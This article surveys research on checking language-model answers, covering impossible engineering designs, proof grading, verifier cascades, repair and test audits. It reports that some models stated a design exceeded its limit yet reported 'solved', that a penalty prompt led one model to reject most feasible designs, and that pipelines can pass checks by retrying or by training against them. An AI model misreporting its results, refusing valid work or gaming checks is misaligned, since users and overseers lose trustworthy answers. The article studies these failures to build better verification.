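Some problems concern a steel beam that collapses under too much load, and others concern a turbine disk that bursts if it spins too fast. For each design, two programs with different algorithms computed the limit, c. The researchers then set the stated load or speed, d, at a known margin from it:

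m = d/c − 1.

For example, one beam collapses at 1.701 times its basic load, but in the problem it carries 2.211 times its basic load. That is 30% more than the load at which it collapses, so its margin is 0.30.

Each beam problem asks for four quantities. Three don't depend on the stated load, so they have valid answers even if the beam can't carry it. The fourth is the bending moment that remains after the load is removed, which has no valid value if the beam collapses first. The model had to report one status for all four quantities, and the prompt didn't mention that some problems were impossible.

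The table shows the results for eight of the models. The last column gives the number of times each model calculated the exact limit when a separate question asked only for that.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Possible designs rejected (of 38) | Precise limits (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
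| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also rejected all 32 impossible designs in a second set, where the margins were as small as 0.01%. In total, each model rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. Gemini 4 Argon and Opus 5 both scored low on beams, but for different reasons. Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer for 15 of the 20, mostly because it ran out of time.

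Poor calculation doesn't explain why Opus 5 accepted 19 impossible beams. It solved all 20 possible beams correctly. Every model's median error on the limits was at most 0.014%, while some of the beams Opus 5 accepted were 10% or 30% beyond collapse.

In many cases the evidence was in the reply itself. For one beam 30% beyond collapse, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, gave the bending moment for a beam at the point of collapse, and reported "solved". Yang and Wang used a text-matching rule to sort 74 replies in which Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted an impossible design:

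- In 27 replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or wrote down a limit below the stated load or speed.
- In 29, the answers fitted a changed problem in which the design was possible, such as a beam with a stronger section at the middle support.
- The other 18 showed no sign that the model had compared the load with the limit.

The changed problem was partly due to the original wording. The beam's cross-section changes at the middle support, and the text didn't say that the weaker side determines the beam's strength there. If the stronger side is used instead, 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible. Yang and Wang therefore reran the beams with a text that stated the weaker-side rule and declared all data exact. Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20, compared with none in a simultaneous run with the original text. It accepted the other 15, even though it said in 13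 of those replies that the load was impossible.

### Asking only whether the design is possible

Yang and Wang then wrote 80 new designs, half of them impossible, and stated all the assumptions. When Opus 5 had to give full answers with a single status, it accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs. When asked only whether the beam could reach the stated load without collapsing, or the disk the stated speed without bursting, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones.

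The difference was largest near the collapse limit. Ten of the beams were past the limit by only 0.03% or 0.1%. Opus 5 rejected none of these in its full answers, but rejected all ten when asked only about feasibility.

The narrower question also helped two other models. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 impossible beams. GPT-6 Luna had wrongly rejected 10 to 13 of 20 possible disks in full answers. With the narrower question, it rejected none of the possible disks and correctly rejected 14 of the 20 impossible ones.

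These samples are small for estimating false alarms, since seeing none on 40 possible designs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. At that rate, if 1% of a pipeline's designs were impossible, only about one alarm in ten would flag an impossible design. Yang and Wang suggest asking a feasibility question before accepting a full answer, but say its benefit needs testing.

### Status rules, penalties and tools

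Changing the request for a full answer had less predictable effects. The instruction in the ordinary prompt was to report "cannot solve" if the model couldn't give a valid answer. In a reworded version, the condition was that any requested quantity had no valid value, so it depended on the problem rather than the model's ability. In a third version, each quantity had its own status. With these three versions, in order, Opus 5 rejected 3, 10 and 14 of the 20 impossible designs on the original beams, without false alarms.

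The gain from separate statuses did not carry over reliably to new designs. Opus 5 rejected 19 of 40 impossible new designs with the reworded single status and 20 with separate statuses, because a decline on disks mostly cancelled out an improvement on beams.

Opus 5 rejected more impossible beams when the question asked for more quantities that do have answers: 18 out of 20, up from 14. Yang and Wang had predicted a drop of at least 30 percentage points, because a model might miss an impossible beam by reporting "solved" to avoid discarding its three valid answers. The cause of the misses is still unclear.

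They also tried a penalty for wrong answers. The prompt promised 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if p is above 90%. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 5, and Opus 5 all 18 instead of 9, neither with any false alarms. Only the gain for Opus 4.8 was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But Claude Haiku 5.5 also rejected 16 of the 20 *possible* beams. A penalty can make a model decline more often without making it any better at telling good designs from bad ones.

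A Python tool made no detectable difference to the two models that received one, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. In 22 of the 28 replies in which Opus 5 accepted an impossible design, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

Stating the limit in the prompt worked much better. With a note giving the limit and whether the load or speed was above or below it, the models rejected impossible designs in 159 of 160 replies. However, most of the improvement may have come from the words "above" and "below".

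It is safer for a pipeline to compare numbers in code than to leave the comparison to the model. In one test, Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to give the collapse load as an extra answer. It gave 1.162 for a beam that was supposed to carry 1.511, and still reported "solved". One line of code comparing the two numbers would have rejected this design.

### When a verdict doesn't affect the answer

The gap between how well a model can judge an answer and how it acts on that judgement also appears outside engineering. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran over ten million trials with twelve models and separately measured how often a model solved a problem, how often it correctly judged a proposed answer, and how often it adopted that answer when a tool or user supplied it.

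In logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. In some science problems, the share reached 99.4%. Models were also more easily persuaded by a wrong answer that they were already likely to give. Suppose a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. A model that tends to make this mistake itself is more likely to accept 137 than a model that tends to make different mistakes.

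A pipeline should therefore use ordinary code to read the verdict and decide whether the answer goes any further, rather than show a model a doubtful answer with a warning and rely on the model to act on it.

### What makes an answer hard to check

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied checking as a skill of its own. They had 15 models, all now fairly old, solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judge one another's solutions.

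Verifiers wrongly rejected more correct solutions when they found the problem hard, because they often solved it themselves and compared the results. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of these false alarms. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the detection rate.

The detection rate depended more on which model had written the solution. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible errors. Stronger models tend to go wrong by overlooking something early and then reasoning consistently from there.

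Alarms from any fallible check become less reliable as a pipeline improves, and a falling detection rate makes this worse. Suppose a builder switches to a better model, which lowers the share of wrong answers from 30% to 5%, while the verifier's detection rate falls from 68% to 17% and its false-alarm rate stays at 10%. The share of alarms that are real then falls from 74% to 8%. The share of all answers that are wrong and get through also falls, from about 10% to 4%, but only because the pipeline makes fewer errors.

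Verifiers that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking answers too. This relationship was nearly linear for problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65% (guessing would score 50%), so using a stronger verifier from this group helped little.

### Bare answers and persuasive reasoning

A verifier that sees only the question and a final answer has little evidence to judge by unless it can work out the answer itself. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a test on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, in which one model proposed an answer and a second judged whether it was correct. Averaged over eight pairs of models, the chance that the second model rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one was 46%, compared with 50% for guessing.

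The study's explanation is that a model that can't reliably solve a problem can't reliably judge an answer to it. The form of the request may also matter, because an immediate yes or no leaves the model no room to calculate. The same study got a better result, 66%, by measuring how far the second model's predictions departed from the first model's text instead of asking for a verdict.

The result checks in MedPhysBench showed that stronger models can do much better with bare numbers. The near-chance result is therefore a reason to distrust weak verifiers and quick verdicts, not evidence of a general limit.

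Showing a verifier the reasoning behind an answer gives it more to check, but can also lead it to accept wrong answers. In one test from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of answers without the reasoning and 93.6% with it. The reported shares of wrong verdicts imply that, with the reasoning, the share of correct answers it rejected fell from 24% to 1%, but the share of wrong answers it caught also fell, from 43% to 9%.

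### Is checking easier than solving?

Many arguments for using models as verifiers assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For instance, multiplying two numbers to confirm a factorisation is far easier than finding the factors. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish this computational gap from two others: people and models can recognise a fact they couldn't recall, and can prefer good writing they couldn't produce.

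To study the gap between confirming facts and stating them, the researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and they kept the ability to confirm it longer when training moved on to other facts. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models stated only the new answer while confirming both the new and the old.

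A verifier asked to confirm an input that changes over time may not notice that the value is out of date. If asked whether fuel costs 10 cents per kWh, it might say yes whether that is this year's price or last year's. It is better to have the verifier state the price, ideally from a source, and to compare the two figures in code.

For mathematical reasoning, the evidence also favours checking, at least slightly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own proofs. Each model's verdicts were right more often than its steps were. Approving every step would have made the verdicts exactly as accurate as the steps, so each model must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

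Training a model to solve problems doesn't always make it better at checking solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. The trained models then judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
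|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems does not make a model better at checking answers. Their results for the two smaller models fit this, but the largest improved at checking nearly as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. Learning to check improved solving more consistently. Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and the largest used only a quarter as much text to do so.

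### Grading mathematical proofs

Proofs are hard to review because a single gap can invalidate a long, otherwise correct argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 AI-written proofs, at undergraduate and doctoral level, that mathematicians had already assessed. The third column below counts a rejection only if the model's reasons also agreed with the mathematicians'.

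| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

The rates are probably worse than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an AI checker had given mixed verdicts. The models are also older than the best ones in the beam study. Even so, the graders in the table differ greatly in strictness. Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof but missed most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more errors, but 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in one analysis failed for trivial reasons, such as unusual notation or a step that mathematicians normally leave out.

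On a subset of doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (a correlation of −0.49), so skill at proving was a poor guide to overall skill at grading. GPT-5.5 also overlooked kinds of error it seldom made. Incomplete arguments and similar structural faults accounted for 2 of its 94 failures as a prover but 25 of the 112 errors it missed as a grader.

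Training a verifier on expert assessments helped. On 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues had kept out of the training, their verifier rejected 85% of the invalid proofs and 21% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 80% of the invalid proofs and 37% of the valid ones.

The trained verifier reviews each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight reviews. This raised the share of invalid proofs it caught from 77% to 85%, and the share of valid proofs it rejected from 19% to 21%. If the reviews had made independent errors, the verifier would have caught nearly every invalid proof but also rejected about 80% of the valid ones. The small changes show that the reviews mostly made the same errors, as repeated estimates from one model do.

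Other studies of proof grading reach different conclusions, depending on the proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a jury of three models that graded solutions to the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. The jury's score matched the human graders' for almost all solutions. Two of the three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, individually scored some models' solutions too high.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by planting subtle errors in correct solutions from the 2025 olympiad. Two experts and 20 models graded 48 of these solutions from 0 to 7. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No model agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other.

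A research-level proof that a model judge accepts still has a considerable chance of being wrong. For *LemmaBench* (2026), mathematicians reviewed 44 accepted proofs and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote them. The judge had accepted proofs for only 7% to 12% of the lemmas, so most of the proofs it checked were probably wrong. When wrong proofs are so common, even a judge that misses few errors can accept a substantial number of them relative to the correct ones.

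### Should language models verify language models?

Some researchers argue that language models shouldn't be used to judge final answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a verifier. Its verdicts must track the truth, it must use far fewer resources than producing an answer does, and a model trained to satisfy it must not be able to win approval for false claims. On this view, only formal tools such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of a game meet all three conditions, and any model judge will approve false claims if another model is trained against it hard enough.

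The argument is strongest when a system optimises against its verifier, for example by generating many candidates and returning the one with the highest score. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality delivered only half the improvement of a perfect verifier. There is much less optimisation pressure on a verifier that judges one answer once and has no influence on how the pipeline produced it.

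The evidence doesn't support a blanket ban on using language models to check final answers. Two models made no mistakes on 140 designs each in the beam and disk study, and five did nearly as well in MedPhysBench. But both studies used problems with definite answers that these models could calculate themselves. Performance was much weaker on difficult proofs, and the results for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 show that a good result for one model is little evidence about its predecessor. No language model is a sound check, so both its alarms and its approvals may be wrong. Where code can test a property exactly, a model's opinion adds nothing to that test.

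### Wording the question

When the final answer is a number, calculating it a second time and comparing the two results in code is often better than asking a model to grade it. Asking the model directly is more useful for deciding whether the task has an answer at all, and for reviewing work that code can't compare.

A feasibility question should be separate from the request to solve the problem, and it should ask for the relevant figure as well as a verdict. For the pool, a builder could write:

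> The boiler delivers at most 30 kW. Treat all the data as exact. Calculate the heat in kW that the pool loses through evaporation. Then state, yes or no, whether the boiler can replace all of it.

The code itself should compare the reported heat loss with 30 kW and raise an alarm if the result contradicts the model's yes-or-no verdict. The calculation comes before the verdict so that the model can base the verdict on it.

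A request to review the working needs different instructions:

> This calculation may or may not contain an error. Recalculate each step from the original question, and look for factors the calculation wrongly omits. Answer "wrong" only if an error changes the bill by more than 1%, and identify the error. Ignore differences in notation and rounding. If the question doesn't give enough information to decide, answer "undecided".

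The prompt's first sentence avoids suggesting either verdict. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) uses a similar approach for choosing among several solutions, with a prompt that warns that "all of them may be wrong" and lets the model select none. The instruction to look for missing factors targets errors like the omitted boiler efficiency. The 1% threshold guards against the strictness that made GPT-5.5 reject valid proofs. Asking the model to identify the error makes it possible to check whether an alarm is justified.

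When the critic and the solver came from the same model family, Niarchos and colleagues found no benefit from strict or adversarial criticism, and lenient criticism sometimes did better.

The builder should test any prompt on correct answers as well as planted errors, because a prompt that makes one model more careful can make another reject almost everything. The builder should also repeat the test over time. With the same prompt and the same 18 impossible disks, Opus 5 rejected 9 in Yang and Wang's first run and 13 about nine days later.

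## Combining the checks and acting on an alarm

No check catches every error, and the most thorough ones use a lot of resources, so a verifier normally combines several. The table shows which kinds of check catch the pool's four planted errors, with the checks ordered roughly by resource use.

| Check | Unit slip | Days used for hours | Boiler efficiency left out | Vapour pressure of the room air not subtracted | Condition |
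|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy balance | No | No | Yes | No | The 0.85 comes from the question |
| Round trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The verifier uses its own constants and works back to the humidity |
| Limiting cases and directions of change | No | No | Yes | Yes | The verifier can rerun the pipeline's formula |
| Rough estimate | Yes | Yes | No | No | The estimate is near 40,000 euros and the threshold is a factor of 10 |
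| Second calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It doesn't repeat the error |
| Language model reviews the working | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | The model is strong enough; missing factors are the hardest to notice |

The rough estimate catches only the two large errors. The reruns catch only the other two, which change how the bill responds to its inputs. Neither check requires the builder to work out the exact bill. The energy balance catches nothing new here because the reruns already catch the missing efficiency, but it is still worth including because it is sound and takes one line of code.

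The round trip catches all four errors on its own, but it is a second calculation run backwards, so a builder who forgot the boiler efficiency when writing it would miss the same omission in the pipeline. It suits a pipeline that answers many questions about pools, because someone can write the reverse formula once and test it carefully. If the questions vary, a second model that works from the original question is more practical. Either check would also catch a 20% error in the heat per kilogram, which the estimate and the reruns would miss.

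*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that also starts with the checks that take the fewest resources. The pipeline uses a language model to extract measurements of crystals from published papers. It checks each value's format and source, then whether the value is consistent with physical laws, with other papers and with a trained model's predictions, in that order. A person reviews the values that are still in doubt. The paper lists what each layer of checks catches, misses and requires.

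In one run, the pipeline held back 402 of 816 extracted values. Of 112 values it accepted from three papers with known answers, 30 were defective. Simple additional checks caught 21 of these, mostly by applying symmetry rules to every class of crystal. The pipeline had enforced such a rule for only one class.

### Detection rates and false alarms together

Suppose two checks each catch 80% of errors. If they fail independently, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors, so together they catch 96%. If they miss the same errors, together they still catch only 80%.

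*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the cases between these extremes. In one example, half of all answers are wrong, each check catches 70% of wrong answers on average, and any two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the share of wrong answers among those that pass every check.

| Number of checks | If the checks were independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
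|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

A builder who assumed that five checks were independent would underestimate the remaining errors 20-fold. Wrong answers that pass one check are likely to pass the next, because they tend to be the kind that such checks miss.

Adding more checks cannot remove errors that no check can detect. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong and no check can detect 2 of those errors. Even if unlimited checks catch the other 8 and raise no false alarms, 2 of the 92 answers that pass are wrong. Han also shows that if checks repeatedly reject correct answers, adding more checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable. These results come from theory and simulated data.

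In practice, checks of the same kind often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5%), but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Combining different kinds of check works better than repeating one kind. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the known errors, more than two reviews by the same model. Radiotherapy clinics combine reviews by physicists, doctors and therapists with measurements of the radiation. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites a study in which physicists' review of treatment plans caught 63% of errors, and all the checks together caught 97%. *Combining automatic plan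 integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document and checklist* reports that reaching 97% took seven layers of checks, although most layers caught fewer than half of the errors alone.

False alarms accumulate too. If ten checks each flag 2% of correct answers and their false alarms are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

of correct answers. If 1% of the pipeline's answers are wrong, at most about 5% of the alarms are real, even if the checks catch every error. Sound checks don't add to this total, so a builder can use as many as are available.

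Requiring two alarms before the verifier acts would cut the false-alarm rate from 18% to 1.6%, but this rule works badly with checks chosen for their different blind spots. For the pool, each of the four errors triggers only one of the two checks, the estimate or the reruns, so a verifier that required both would catch none of them.

One oversensitive check can spoil a combination of checks. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) audited the confidence score that their company's system uses to decide whether to show or withhold answers to database questions. One rule withheld any answer containing a claim that the data did not support. It applied to 30% of answers, and 71.9% of those were right, compared with 72.9% of all answers, so the rule barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Most of the unsupported claims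 were in the commentary around the answer. Overall, the score withheld 43.7% of wrong answers and 35.7% of correct ones.

On a second set of questions, Venkat and Anjali then tested a simpler rule based mainly on whether five attempts at the same question agreed. The share of correct answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%, but the share of wrong answers withheld also fell, from 54.8% to 35.6%.

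### When the total disagrees with an estimate

A rough estimate may contradict an answer whose components all look right. How strong this evidence is depends on the uncertainty of both numbers. Suppose the answer is the product of five components, each with an independent uncertainty of 0.1 powers of ten (about 26%). The uncertainty of the product is then

0.1 × √5 = 0.22 powers of ten.

If the estimate has an uncertainty of 0.5, the difference between the estimate and the answer has an uncertainty of √(0.22² + 0.5²) = 0.55. A tenfold disagreement is one power of ten, or 1.8 standard deviations. About 7% of correct answers would disagree with the estimate by at least that much.

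Averaging the two numbers does not fix a unit slip, because the average of a correct estimate and an answer that is 1,000 times too large is still far too large. If the only errors were the ordinary uncertainties in the two numbers, the best guess would be a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, with five sixths of the weight on the assembled answer because it is more precise.

The verifier therefore needs to estimate how likely a gross error is. Suppose 5% of assembled answers contain a gross error, and that the error is equally likely, on a logarithmic scale, to be any size up to 1,000-fold in either direction. A tenfold disagreement then raises the probability of a gross error only from 5% to 6%, but a hundredfold disagreement raises it to 90%. It makes sense to run another check after a tenfold disagreement, but the pipeline should withhold the answer after a hundredfold one.

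### Judging the parts or the whole

Similar conflicts arise when several reviewers vote. Suppose three reviewers check the pool's heat loss and its conversion into euros, and each accepts the bill only after judging both correct.

| Reviewer | Is the heat loss right? | Is the conversion right? | Is the bill right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
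| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities of the reviewers accept both parts but reject the bill that follows from them, even though each reviewer is consistent. This is called the doctrinal paradox or discursive dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example with the same pattern, in which three judges decide whether someone broke a contract.

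The problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. For questions linked in this way, no voting method can meet all of the following conditions unless it simply copies one voter:

- It works for every combination of consistent opinions.
- It always gives a complete and consistent result.
- It decides each question only from the votes on that question.
- It respects unanimous votes.

A pipeline can avoid the contradiction in two ways. In the premise-based procedure, the reviewers vote on the parts, and those votes determine the verdict on the whole. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the whole.

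Christian List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* shows that either procedure can be better at finding the truth. Suppose each reviewer judges each part correctly 65% of the time, independently of the others. A reviewer then accepts both parts of a correct bill only 0.65² = 42% of the time. With three reviewers, voting on the parts accepts a correct bill 52% of the time, while voting on the whole accepts it 38% of the time. As the number of reviewers grows, these figures approach 100% and zero, respectively. But with three reviewers, voting on the parts also accepts a bill with one faulty part 20% of the time, compared with 13% for voting on the whole.

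Voting on the overall verdict is better when reviewers can tell that something is wrong but not where. In List's example, a panel assesses the safety of a space shuttle. One of five components is faulty, and each expert has a 60% chance of noticing a problem but only a 12% chance of blaming any particular component. In a large panel, a majority will reject the shuttle as a whole, but separate votes on the components will pass all five.

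The pool calculation has both types of error. Only a check on the total, or on how the pipeline combined the components, can catch the unit slip, while an expert is more likely to notice the vapour-pressure error in the evaporation rate than in the bill. A verifier should therefore give more weight to whichever level it can judge directly, rather than always favour the components or the total. List's calculations also assume that reviewers make errors independently, which language models often don't.

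### Responding to an alarm

An alarm justifies withholding the answer if it comes from a sound check, but only further investigation if the check is fallible. The pipeline can recompute the answer, look for the faulty component or ask a person. If a recomputed answer differs from the old one, the pipeline should run the checks on both.

The size of a discrepancy can help locate the fault. In the pool's round trip, for example, a recovered evaporation rate 1,000 times too large suggests a unit error, and one 24 times too small suggests that the pipeline used days instead of hours. If the builder does not recognise the ratio, they can replace the components one at a time with independently calculated values and see which replacement removes the discrepancy. If none does, the fault may be in how the pipeline combined them.

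Manoj and colleagues use the same idea for automatic corrections. If a value differs from the median of other reports by a factor close to a whole power of ten, their system proposes a correction for a misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit. It stores the correction as a hypothesis and never overwrites the original value, so a person can reverse the decision.

### When repair does harm

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives a condition for when retrying flagged answers does more good than harm. Let π be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the share of those that a retry repairs, and D the share of flagged correct answers that a retry damages. Retrying repairs πR of the flagged answers and damages (1 − π)D of them, so it helps only if

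π > D / (R + D).

Hegde tested this on school-level word problems with LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model. The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 87.6% were wrong. Retrying repaired 58 of the roughly 473 wrong answers and damaged 50 of the 67 correct ones. At these rates, retrying helps only if π exceeds 86%, so it barely helped even with a detector this precise. A better solver would repair more and damage less, so a builder has to measure R and D for the pipeline's own model.

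Better repair methods can still do more harm than good if errors are rare, because they damage some correct answers. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three methods on 647 wrong answers and 543 correct ones. The best method repaired 40.3% of the wrong answers and damaged 4.1% of the correct ones, for a net gain of 239 correct answers. The other two damaged a similar share but repaired only 9.4% and 12.2%.

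More than half of the answers in that test were wrong. If the best method's rates carried over to a pipeline with 50 wrong answers in 1,000, the method would correct 20 of them but make 39 correct answers wrong, leaving 69 wrong answers. It would reduce the number of wrong answers only if more than about 9% were wrong to begin with.

The method of repair also affects how many correct answers become wrong. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), rewriting flagged answers from scratch made 4.5% of initially correct answers wrong, compared with 14% when the model repeatedly refined its own answers.

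### An audit in environmental science

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 436 calculation problems from 13 textbooks. Each problem has a reference program that computes the answer. The researchers found that their automated auditors flagged too much to decide anything alone, and an expert read every problem, program and answer before release.

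When the researchers ran an automatic audit on these approved programs, it still flagged 154 of them, or 35%. Some programs raised more than one signal:

| Signal | Programs flagged |
|---|---|
| The code contains a number that is not on a list of accepted constants | 103 |
| Changing an input doesn't change the output | 62 |
| Changing an input makes the program fail | 7 |
| The output has the wrong sign or moves in the wrong direction | 6 |

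Many of the flagged numbers were legitimate, such as the coefficients of a standard formula for vapour pressure. The experts may have missed some errors, so not every flag is necessarily false. But the test of signs and directions flagged only 1.4% of the programs, while the search for unfamiliar numbers flagged 24%, so a builder should measure each check separately.

During construction, a flag only marked an item as suspect. An expert then decided whether to repair, regenerate or remove it, and every repaired item had to go through all the checks again.

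Ran and colleagues also audited the answer key of another benchmark. They flagged a problem only if it met two conditions. Two models had to consider it defective, and two other models, working without the key, had to either agree on an answer that differed from the key or contradict each other. The check flagged 21 of 67 problem templates. An expert inspected all 21 and cleared two, whose answers were correct but in different units.

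Agreement between models would have been a poor substitute for the experts. On one problem, 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value, which was exactly half the correct one. A pipeline that resolved alarms by majority vote would have replaced the correct answer with the wrong one.

### Testing a verifier before use

A builder can measure a verifier by running it on correct answers and on copies with planted errors:

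1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones users will ask.
2. Plant one error in each copy, record its kind and size, and rerun all later steps so that the rest of the answer is consistent with the error.
3. Run every check on every copy and on the unaltered answers, without stopping at the first alarm.
4. Report the detection rate for each kind and size of error, and the false-alarm rate on the unaltered answers.

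By running every check, the builder can see which ones miss the same errors and calculate the combined rates directly instead of assuming the checks are independent. Separate rates for each kind of error matter because an average can hide a kind that the checks miss. Li and Hai's tests, for example, caught every confusion of minimum and maximum but no case in which all costs were doubled.

Venkat and Anjali's audit shows why the unaltered answers are essential. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The score withheld every answer with an error that ordinary code could detect, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist. For the four kinds that required a language model's judgement, it withheld 70% to 90% of the answers. But it had withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before the researchers altered them, so part of this apparent detection was not a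 response to the planted errors.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to catch than real ones. Venkat and Anjali's score withheld at least 70% of each kind of planted error but only 43.7% of the answering model's own wrong answers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares planted and real errors on the same computer-chip designs. Twelve language models missed 28 of 504 real errors and 9 of 504 planted ones, and rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs. Real errors may be harder to notice than a single altered symbol because they are part of code that a model generated to look right. A builder should therefore add real errors from the pipeline's history to the test whenever possible.

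The test set needs checking too. In *RTLReviewBench*, three faulty test items caused all the apparent misses in one group of errors, where most models had initially seemed to miss 30% to 50%.

The mix of planted errors affects the overall detection rate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, spread evenly across categories. Every system missed the same 7 errors, and omissions were difficult for all the systems. If omissions are more common in real papers than in the test, the overall rate is too high. The builder can correct for this by weighting the detection rate for each kind of error by how often that kind occurs in practice.

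Small tests leave considerable uncertainty. Catching all 60 planted errors of one kind is still consistent with a true detection rate of 94%. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 370 correct answers with no false alarms.

The builder should repeat the test whenever the pipeline's model or the verifier's model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies of verifiers used in training language models, reports that a verifier's errors change as the model it checks improves. It recommends measuring the verifier on that model's outputs.

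## Pipelines that pass the checks without being right

A check that catches most ordinary mistakes can catch far fewer once the pipeline has access to the check's criteria, retries until an answer passes, or contains models trained to pass the check. The check removes the wrong answers it can detect, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones it can't detect. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

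### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong answers and the pipeline is allowed up to ten attempts at a question. If every attempt is wrong and contains a new mistake, the check has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of catching all ten, so a wrong answer gets through about 65% of the time.

The table applies this to 1,000 questions. The pipeline always gets 900 of them right and 100 wrong, and the check never flags a correct answer.

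| Attempts allowed | Wrong answers that pass | Questions left without an answer | Share of passing answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 27 | 73 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 65 | 35 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 96 | 4 | 9.6% |

A builder who watches only the third column might think the pipeline is improving, but it hasn't answered one more question correctly.

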